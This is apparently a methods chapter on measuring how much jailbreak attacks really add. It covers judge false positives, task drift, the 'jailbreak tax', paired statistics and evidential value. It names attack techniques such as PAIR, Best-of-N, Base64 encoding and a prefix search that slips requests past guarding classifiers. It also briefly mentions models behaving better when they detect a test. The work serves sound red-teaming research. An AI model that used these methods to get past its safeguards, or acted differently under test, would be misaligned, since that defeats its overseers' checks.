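Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it also counts as successes. Suppose each behaviour gets one answer and the true success rate is *a*. The judge then counts a fraction TPR of the real successes and a fraction FPR of everything else, so the expected measured rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is

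$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

In the hypothetical example below, the true success rate is 10% with and without the attack. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 0.9 in both cases, but its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.05 on answers to plain requests and 0.20 on answers to the attack.

| | Real successes counted (%) | Failures counted as successes (%) | Measured rate (%) |
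|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Attack | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.20 × 90 = 18.0 | 27.0 |

The attack seems to double the success rate and add 13.5 points, but its true added value is zero.

A judge with the same error rates on both sides can't create a gain in this way. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (true positive rate − false positive rate), so the errors only make a real gain look smaller. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automatic judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other answers. At those rates on both sides, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 15.

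False positives matter most on a target that resists, because nearly all attacks on it fail. In the invented case, raising the FPR by one point adds 0.9 points to the measured rate, while lowering the TPR by one point removes only 0.1.

A comparison between two targets can still be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both targets have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first target, but 0.76 and 0.16 on the second.

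### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that it is a standard way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. In the invented case, it gives 10% for both the plain request, (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, and the attack, (0.27 − 0.20)/0.70.

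The correction requires people to label a sample of answers, including some that the judge rejected, and to do so separately for the attack and the control. If a tester instead pools the two sets and uses the average FPR of 0.125 for both, the corrected rates become 1.3% and 18.7%. The difference is 17.4 points, so the correction has made the false gain larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. Reusing one set of labels for several target models assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them.

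The MLCommons benchmark shows that a judge's error rates on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another. Maple and colleagues tested their judge on 859 human-labelled answers, and it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, the benchmark should have measured an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every answer was safe. It measured 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, so correcting for the judge's errors would give negative rates for both. The judge must therefore have had a much lower false-positive rate on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones. The labelled answers came from 15 requests put through ten attacks, and may have included more borderline cases. Maple and colleagues caution that the judge's errors may differ between attacks and between conditions, which leaves the true size of their 7.57-point gap uncertain.

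Real successes are often rare, so a random sample may contain too few of them to estimate the TPR. If 10% of answers are successes, labelling 200 answers yields only about 20. A tester can instead sample the judge's acceptances and rejections separately and use

$$a=\mathrm{ASR}\cdot P+(1-\mathrm{ASR})\cdot M$$

where *P* is the judge's precision, meaning the share of its accepted answers that are real successes, and *M* is the share of its rejected answers that are. For the attack in the invented case, *P* is one third and *M* is 1.4%, which again gives 10%.

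*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked two judges of attacks on AI agents by sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected attacks. A human check matched one judge's verdicts 94% of the time and the other's 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had counted an attack as a success although its required effect never happened. Since all the errors were in the accepted half of each sample, about 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were wrong.

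Labelling only the accepted answers takes even less work. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends reporting a success rate corrected for precision, along with the judge's precision and recall (the TPR) on human-labelled answers. The corrected rate is the measured rate times precision, which equals TPR · *a*, so it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. In the invented case, it is 9% on both sides, which correctly shows no added value. The corrected rate would mislead if the attack also made real successes harder for the judge to recognise.

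None of these error rates for single answers applies directly to ASR@*N*, because false positives build up over many tries. The tester needs to measure errors in the final verdict for each behaviour, or have people read the accepted answers.

### Why attacks change the error rates

Attacks often produce answers unlike the ones developers used to validate the judge. A prompt full of scrambled text or strange symbols can confuse the target, and its answer may then contain alarming words without helping anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues, who found that common judges wrongly counted made-up answers of this kind as successes. Huang and colleagues, who introduced Generation Exploitation, found that their own judge had accepted answers containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, and they filtered those answers out.

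Judges that search for stock refusal phrases are especially prone to this error, because they count any answer that isn't an obvious refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with 17 jailbreaks on four models. Five people rated the 1,361 answers, and the median rating was treated as the correct score. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the average answer by 0.484. It also tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones, with a rank correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking. The HarmBench classifier overestimated by only 0.013, and its rank correlation was 0.819.

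The target's style can also cause scoring errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. HarmBench's success rates also changed when the target was allowed to write more, and they suggest this may be because judge errors vary with answer length. If so, an attack that changes the length of answers could change its measured success rate without changing how much the target complies.

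Some errors hide successful attacks instead. Gao put harmless framing around harmful answers from HarmBench's validation set, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge and the framing. Adding a single refusal sentence at the start reversed them 39% to 88% of the time. The verdicts of a classifier trained for the task changed at most 6.7% of the time. A chat-model judge may therefore underrate an attack that gets the target to present its answer as fiction or to open with a disclaimer.

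A judge's own safety training could also lower the count. *ADVERSA* (2026) suggests that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may score harmful answers too cautiously. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judging methods and used an uncensored model for the five that rely on a general language model, to avoid refusals by the judge.

### What people found in the accepted answers

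*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked a large number of apparent successes by hand. The team ran plain requests, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench behaviours. A fine-tuned judge from Souly and colleagues picked out the answers that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. They rated 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that number, but this appears to be a slip, since it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common.)

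The same judge had shown almost no bias in the 2024 study. It may have done so much worse here partly because Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request. If one answer in a thousand is a real success, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01 will be wrong about 92% of the answers it accepts.

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, and found that their accuracy was often close to chance. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people about 93% of the time in its developers' tests, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. The judges would do better in ordinary use, because the first judge had already marked every answer in this test as harmful, so the test contained no obvious refusals. For the same reason, the labels give that judge's precision but not its TPR or FPR.

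In one comparison, scoring errors were large enough to reverse a ranking. Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction underrates an attack when the judge has accepted several of its answers for the same behaviour, since only one of them has to really succeed. The team recommends collecting more than one accepted answer per behaviour before counting a success. Hughes and colleagues avoided the problem in their own Best-of-N figures by reading the flagged answers.

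An attack that uses a judge's score to improve its prompts may end up with prompts that exploit the judge's errors. REINFORCE-GCG optimises such a score. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to that attack, the judge JailJudge had a 48% chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, slightly worse than guessing. The figure was 64% for GCG, which doesn't use a judge. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning could have the same problem, which may partly explain why Red-TTT's gain shrank under a different judge.

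Combining several judges is unlikely to solve the problem, because on some behaviours the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Attacks that change the task

A judge can assess an answer correctly and still credit the attack with something it didn't do. One way is for the prompt to drift towards a milder request. If the behaviour is to write working malware and the attacker ends up asking how antivirus software detects malware, the target may answer fully without having done anything it should have refused. Plain requests can't drift, so this error inflates only the attack's side of the comparison. (A list of requests that were harmless to begin with inflates both.)

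Researchers have tried to prevent drift by checking either the prompt or the answer. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), which introduced the attacker of that name, describes a small classifier that identifies the request in an attack prompt and checks whether it still includes the original goal. The main nouns and actions must appear explicitly, though close synonyms are allowed. This catches drift before the target answers, but it could also reject a disguised prompt that would have obtained the original behaviour.

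*SEMA* (2026) checks the answer instead. Its attacker plans a conversation, and the reward depends on whether the target's last answer fits the original request and on how harmful and detailed that answer is. Checking the answer suits conversations better, because each message may look harmless by itself. For an evaluation, the simplest safeguard is to show the judge the original request next to the answer, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with its human labellers.

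The attacker can also change the task by writing the harmful content itself and having the target repeat, translate or tidy it. The target's answer is then harmful by most standards, but it tells the user nothing that wasn't already in the prompt. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to get past refusals, they gave no reward for attacks that already contained the disallowed content and asked only for a superficial change, or for attacks that didn't resemble a plausible user's conversation.

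A tester who uses filters like these should also apply them to the untuned attacker. Without a filter, that attacker could score easy successes by copying, which the trained attacker has learned to avoid, and training would seem to add less than it does.

ASTPrompter's separate scores address a related problem, which is that either model may write the unsafe text. If Hardy and colleagues had used the combined score, the gain over the untuned attacker would have been 55.1 points instead of 36.4, because the trained attacker writes much more unsafe text than the untuned one. The extra 18.7 points come at least partly from the attacker's own text, so they shouldn't count as a finding about the target.

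Scoring only the target's output still doesn't catch copying, because that output includes any text the target repeats from the prompt. A tester could remove the repeated text and judge only the rest. A tester could also run the judge on the attack prompt as if it were an answer. If the prompt counts as a success, the target may have contributed very little.

For agents, graders can often check whether an action happened instead of judging text. The reviewers in *Defense-as-Skill* looked for the required effect in the record of the agent's actions, and didn't count an attack as successful just because the agent had read malicious content. Human review also matters when success is rare. On one set of human-written prompt injections, the only recorded success against GPT-5.6 was a grading error, so the corrected success rate was zero.

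### Compliance that isn't useful

Souly and colleagues argued in 2024 that many reported jailbreaks were successful only in that the target hadn't refused. One published attack, which translated requests into Scots Gaelic, had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. An example in the original paper looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full answers they obtained contained nothing that would help anyone make explosives.

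Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore scores how much an answer helps with the request:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model judges whether the target refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. Both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested on 313 requests scored far below their published success rates. PAIR and PAP were the most effective.

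The low scores could have come from partial refusals, so Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make a model less able to answer. They used the jailbreaks on harmful requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on harmless multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o. Neither test should trigger refusals, so a lower score meant a worse answer. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals on other models tended to reduce performance the most.

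Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{u_{\text{base}}-u_{\text{jail}}}{u_{\text{base}}}$$

where *u*_base is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and *u*_jail is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got past the refusal.

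The tax reached 92% in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of school-level problems. When it had been instructed to refuse them and PAIR was used to jailbreak it, only about 8% of its jailbroken answers were right, a tax of 91%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax.

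They also rewrote mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The baseline was the same kind of problem rewritten with unicorns and other harmless oddities, to control for the effect of strange wording.

Some of the accuracy drop attributed to PAIR (its "jailbreak tax") may come from changes to the question. PAIR's attacker model rewrites the prompt, and if it changes a number, the target can solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues used a version of PAIR that told the attacker to change only the text around the question, although the attacker may not always follow this instruction.

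A large tax can make an attack's added value negative. Suppose plain requests get past a model's refusals 10% of the time with no loss of accuracy, and an attack gets past them 60% of the time with PAIR's 91% tax. If the model normally answers 93.9% of questions correctly, the attack raises compliance by 50 percentage points but lowers the share of all questions answered correctly from about 9% to 5%. Measuring compliance is enough for a safeguard test such as HarmBench, but someone estimating the danger of misuse needs to know whether the answers work.

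Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less on recent models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. With the strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost just 2%. This attack automatically searches for a prefix that gets a request past the separate classifiers guarding the model, and it leaves the request itself unchanged.

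Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement in larger models when they compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies' different kinds of jailbreak may explain much of the difference in results. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study hide the request in a cipher, which more capable models are better at decoding. All 28 use fixed templates, so they don't rewrite the question with an attacker model as PAIR does. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

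They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. But jailbreaks still reduce performance on some kinds of task. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by an average of 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks.

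## Planning the comparison and calculating its uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, an attack can seem to add value because the control had worse instructions or because of chance. A tester has to guard against both before the runs start, because the number of behaviours and training runs limits how small a gain the comparison can detect.

### The procedure in order

1. State the claim, including the target, the kind of behaviour, the success criterion and the budget. "Attack training raises the share of behaviours obtained within 50 target queries" is specific enough to test, but "our attacker is stronger" isn't.
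2. Use the ladder of controls to choose one that differs from the attack only in the component the claim is about.
3. Fix the behaviours, the judge, the budget and the target's settings for both sides. The settings include the model version, system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length.
4. Tune the control's prompt as thoroughly as the attack's. If the team tried 30 sets of instructions on the fine-tuned attacker, it should try 30 on the untuned one.
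5. Set aside some behaviours, and if possible some targets, that nobody uses for training, prompt tuning or choosing a checkpoint.
6. Log every attempt, including failures, with its prompt, answer, verdict, random seed and token count.
7. Publish the success rate at every number of tries up to the full budget, using the estimator for ASR@*k*.

For the fifth step, it helps to list the target, requests and judge used to build an attack separately from those used to score it, as Chouldechova and colleagues do. Any overlap between the two lists may favour the attack. In the next version of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues plan to exclude targets that were used to generate or judge the attacks.

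Without detailed logs, a tester often can't correct a mismatched comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Logs can also reveal software faults. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a gateway between the test program and the judges had been storing and reusing the judges' replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were identical copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The same fault on the target's side would ruin a control that repeats the plain request, because every try would return the same stored answer. An attacker that writes a new prompt each time would still get new answers, so it would seem to add more than it does.

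Nguyen and colleagues also recommend publishing the curve in the last step, because results at a single budget don't show how much the extra tries contributed.

### Settings and prompt tuning

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, measured how much the text around a request affects the success rate. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to seven open-weight models and switched three parts of the prompt on and off. The parts were the attack itself, a system prompt telling the model to be cautious and harmless, and a template telling it to open with an agreeable phrase if it knew the answer and otherwise to say that it didn't. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful).

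One of their attacks encoded the request in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and symbols. With this attack and the template, adding the system prompt lowered the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 31.15% to 22.11%. On a version of Zephyr 7B whose only fine-tuning was supervised, the same change raised it from 92.88% to 96.15%. The template had a much larger effect on Zephyr, where the attack succeeded 96.15% of the time with it and never without it. A tester who used the template for the attack but forgot it for the control could therefore measure a gap of 96 points even if both used the same attack.

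Machado and colleagues found all three differences statistically significant with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether ratings tend to be higher in one group than in the other. The test treats the groups as unrelated, although both came from the same 520 requests. In an appendix, they used a second judge and a paired test. The template still had a large effect on Zephyr (58% against 0%), as did the system prompt on Llama 2 (11% with it, 26% without), but the system prompt's small effect on Zephyr disappeared. Some of the paper's other tables mix percentages with fractions or repeat rows for different attacks, so the exact figures need some caution.

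They also looked at 40 papers on language model safety and found that only four, or two by a stricter standard, used any statistical methods to analyse success rates.

An attack's settings also affect its success rate. In their paper on single-configuration success rates, Maple and colleagues ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with three instruction templates and one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of behaviours, while the average was 39.7%. Most of that gap comes from the extra rounds, which also use more queries to the target model. With three rounds, the three templates averaged 59%, so choosing the best one added about 10 percentage points. A team that tunes its own attack but picks a rival's template at random could gain a lead of about that size from the tuning alone.

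### Running both attackers on the same behaviours

Some behaviours are much easier to obtain than others, so if two attackers are given different lists, one may do better only because its list was easier. Running both on the same list removes this source of error and lets the tester analyse the difference between their results on each behaviour. This makes the comparison more precise without extra data (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

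In this invented example, a fine-tuned attacker and its untuned starting checkpoint each attempt the same 200 behaviours with the same budget:

| | Untuned attacker succeeds | Untuned attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned attacker succeeds | 70 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned attacker fails | 12 | 78 |

The fine-tuned attacker obtains 110 behaviours (55%) and the untuned one 82 (41%). Let *c* be the 40 behaviours that only the fine-tuned attacker obtained, *b* the 12 that only the untuned one obtained, and *n* the total. The added value and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary between samples, are

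$$\Delta=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Here Δ is 28/200, or 14 points, and the standard error is 3.5 points. The 95% interval is Δ ± 1.96 × SE, or about 7 to 21 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two rates as coming from separate lists, the interval would widen to about 4 to 24 points. The tester would then need roughly twice as many behaviours to get back to the narrower interval.

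*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used this formula to measure gains from fine-tuning on 100 shared questions. Pairing reduced the standard errors to between 18% and 91% of their unpaired values.

McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 40 to 12 could easily be chance. If training made no difference, each of those 52 behaviours would be equally likely to fall on either side. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the test, with a small correction for counts being whole numbers:

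$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{27^2}{52}\approx 14.0$$

A value this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 comparisons. The other 148 behaviours don't enter the calculation, because the two attackers had the same result on them. When the results differ on fewer than 25 behaviours, the statistics library *evalci* (2026) instead uses an exact calculation, like working out the odds of a run of coin tosses. It also reports an interval, because the test alone doesn't show how large the gain might be.

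The evidence for a gain is the imbalance between 40 and 12. The total of 52 is weak evidence by itself, because two runs of the same attacker would also differ. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran one attack three times with different random seeds, and the correlation between two runs' lists of successes averaged only 0.62. With a success rate of 50%, that correlation implies that two runs would disagree on about 38 of 200 behaviours, with each run succeeding on roughly half of those 38.

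### How many behaviours to use

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for planning. The standard error of a paired difference is often close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the success rate of either system. In the invented example, this gives about 3.5 points, the same as the full formula. Wang derived the rule from tests with right and wrong answers, so it may fit attacks less well.

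By this rule, if success rates are near 50% and the true gain is 10 points, a test on 100 behaviours has about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 behaviours, or nearly 800 if the true gain is 5 points. Many published comparisons use between 50 and 200 behaviours.

Near-duplicate requests add little evidence to a comparison. Five requests for the same phishing email will mostly succeed or fail together, so they provide little more evidence than one. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using a subset of AdvBench that other researchers had cleared of duplicates and near-duplicates.

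Repeating the runs on each behaviour also reduces uncertainty, because it averages out random variation in the sampled outputs. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that sampling outputs usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On a programming test with 164 problems, averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

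### What a bootstrap over behaviours misses

Testers often calculate an interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new list of 200 behaviours at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. The range of results over thousands of such lists gives the interval. This covers only some of the ways a comparison could come out differently:

| Source of variation | What could change in a repeat | Covered by a bootstrap over behaviours? |
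|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | The sample of behaviours | Yes |
| Sampled outputs | The prompts and answers | Yes, if each behaviour's run is independent |
| Training seed | The fine-tuned attacker itself | No |
| Judge | The verdicts | Only random errors on separate answers |

Runs aren't independent if the attacker carries lessons from one behaviour to the next, as AutoRedTeamer and GPT-Red can. An early lucky discovery may then affect many later results, so the tester has to repeat the whole sequence several times to measure this effect.

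The training seed controls random choices such as the order of the training examples. An unusually good seed may help the attacker on nearly every behaviour, so testing on more behaviours won't reveal that the seed was lucky. The effect can be large. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a model fine-tuned in the same way had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Those models were targets, but fine-tuned attackers could vary just as much.

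*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many training runs a comparison needs. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. These numbers match the standard formula for comparing two trained systems with an 80% chance of detecting the gain, where each system needs that many runs. An untuned attacker has no attack-training seed to vary, so about half as many runs of the fine-tuned attacker should be enough.

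Suppose the fine-tuned attacker in the invented example came from a single training run, and results vary across seeds with that same 5-point standard deviation. The standard error rises from 3.5 to √(3.5² + 5²) ≈ 6.1 points, and the interval widens from 7–21 to about 2–26 points. Averaging over five training runs would narrow it to about 6–22.

Judges make both random and systematic errors. In *The Great Pretender*, requiring ten verdicts in a row to agree that an attack had succeeded lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the drop by making the verdicts repeatable, but the judge may still make the same mistakes each time.

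A bootstrap over behaviours can't detect a judge that is consistently too lenient towards one attacker's style. Anand examined this problem using 350,000 ratings of ordinary chatbot answers. Part of the error came from particular judges favouring particular systems, and only adding judges reduces that part. On one benchmark, two judges rating 30 questions gave results as reliable as one judge rating 77. The problem nearly vanished when judges compared two answers side by side, but judges of attack success usually score one answer at a time.

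*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores on 141 safety items. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items. Not all of this variance would bias an estimate of how much the attack adds, because a judge that is equally strict with both attackers lowers both rates. The simplest check is to rescore both attackers' saved answers with a second judge, in addition to correcting for the first judge's errors.

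With enough repeated runs and judges, a tester can estimate several of these sources together. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models for this kind of analysis. These models estimate the difficulty of each test item and divide the total variance among its sources.

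### Why the winner's score is too high

The luck that flatters the best of several checkpoints also flatters the best of several attacks. Suppose a team tests *m* attacks on *n* behaviours, and all of them have the same true success rate *p* as the control. If their errors are independent, the highest measured rate will average about

$$p+e_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *e_m* is the average of the largest of *m* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.2 for five attacks, 1.5 for ten and 1.9 for twenty. With a true rate of 41% and 200 behaviours, the best of twenty attacks would score about 47.5%. It would seem to add 6.5 points even though none of the twenty adds anything. In practice, attacks tested on the same behaviours tend to be lucky together, which reduces the inflation.

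A fresh test set removes this inflation. Suppose the fine-tuned attacker that scored 55% was the best of twenty checkpoints. If it scores 49% on 200 new behaviours and the control again scores 41%, the team should report a gain of 8 points, not 14. Generating new answers for the old behaviours would remove only part of the inflation, since the winning checkpoint may happen to suit those behaviours. If the team looks at the new results and switches to another checkpoint, it needs a third test set.

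Some gaps between the best result and the average reflect real differences between configurations. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the target a cipher. On Mistral 7B, the best configuration succeeded on 81 of 100 behaviours, while the average success rate was 15.9%. If all 36 had been equally good, the best would have scored about 24%. Most of the gap must therefore be real, but the 81% still comes from a search over 36 configurations, so the control should get a comparable search.

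For every behaviour, at least one of the 36 configurations worked, which gives a combined success rate of 100%. But the control for that rate also needs 36 tries per behaviour.

### Checking a published claim

Papers sometimes compare a new attack with the published success rate of an older one instead of running both. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 published attacks under matched settings and got success rates that differed from the originals by 5.7 points on average, from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. A lead of a few points over a published figure is therefore weak evidence that the new attack is better.

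| What to check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The control differs from the attack in one component | Crediting training with gains from search or rewording |
| Both sides had the same budget, and the paper shows results at several budgets | Mistaking extra tries for skill, or relying on a lead that exists at only one budget |
| The researchers ran the control themselves and tuned it equally | Beating a badly configured rival |
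| Behaviours, system prompt, template and target version match | Crediting the attack with the effect of a setting |
| People checked the judge on both sides' answers | Counting the judge's mistakes as successes |
| The paper gives a paired interval for the difference | Mistaking chance for a gain |
| The result covers several training runs | Reporting one lucky attacker |
| The final test used behaviours that played no part in choosing the winner | Reporting the winner's luck as added value |

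## What added value says about the model under test

Even a carefully controlled gain is a better measure of the attack than of the target. A high success rate can mean that the attack is good, that the target is weak, or that the target misbehaves even without an attack. In the invented cases below, a fine-tuned attacker scores 70% on each of three targets, and every setup has the same budget.

| Target | Plain request (%) | Untuned attacker (%) | Fine-tuned attacker (%) | Most likely reading |
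|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 70 | The attack is good |
| B | 2 | 66 | 70 | The target is weak |
| C | 65 | 68 | 70 | The target misbehaves without help |

Attack training adds 60 points on target A, 4 on B and 2 on C. The small gain on C is disappointing for someone selling the attacker, but it is the worst of the three results for the target's developer, because C has a high base rate, meaning people can get most of the prohibited behaviours just by asking.

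The remedies also differ. The developer of A can train the model on the attacker's prompts. Blocking those prompts would achieve little on B, since almost any competent rewording works. The developer of C should first check that the requests are really prohibited and that the judge is accurate, then fix how the model responds to plain requests. There is little point in measuring attacks on C until that is done.

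Low success rates are also ambiguous. If all three setups score 2%, either the target is robust or the attacker is weak, and added value is zero in both cases. A tester has to know how the same attack does on other models to tell which explanation is right.

### What a failed attack proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test is informative only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the attack succeeds if the target is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds if the target is acceptably safe. If *n* independent runs all fail, the odds that the target is unsafe are multiplied by

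$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

The evidence in bits is |log₂ Λ|, so one bit halves the odds. The last column below assumes the tester started with even odds.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Failed runs | Odds multiplied by | Evidence (bits) | Chance that the target is unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 | 50 |

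All three attacks succeed on 90% of unsafe models, but one failure of the first attack is stronger evidence that a model is safe than five failures of the second, and failures of the third are no evidence at all. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration and did not measure them on real attacks.

The formula requires independent runs. If an attacker sends a hundred prompts and learns from each answer, they count as one run, and a second run has to start from scratch with a different seed or operator. Kaur warns that counting the hundred prompts as separate runs is the easiest way to exaggerate the evidence for safety.

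A success multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by *q*₁/*q*₀. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.85, a success raises those odds by only 6%, because the attack usually works on safe models as well.

An attack can therefore add a lot and still be a poor test of which model is behind an interface. In HarmBench's results, the plain request succeeded on 46.0% of behaviours with Mistral 7B and 1.0% with R2D2, while PAIR succeeded on 61.0% and 57.5%. Suppose a tester has access to one of these two models and wants to know which it is. By Kaur's formula, one failed plain request on a random behaviour gives 0.87 bits of evidence that the model is R2D2, and one failed PAIR run gives 0.12. PAIR added 56.5 percentage points on R2D2, but it hardly distinguishes the two models, because it succeeds about equally often on both.

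To apply the formula, a tester must estimate both rates. Estimating *q*₁ requires a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. If the real target behaves better when it detects a test, the reference model will make the attack look more informative than it is. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, but an upper limit on it is enough to calculate the minimum evidential value of a failed attack.

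The argument also depends on what "safe" means. A model might be acceptable for a public chat service because it rarely misbehaves in ordinary use, even though a determined attacker can break it. An attack that breaks every such model can't help anyone choose between them. But if "safe" means withstanding this attack, *q*₀ includes only errors such as the judge's false positives, and one confirmed success is close to proof that the model is unsafe.

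### When one success is enough

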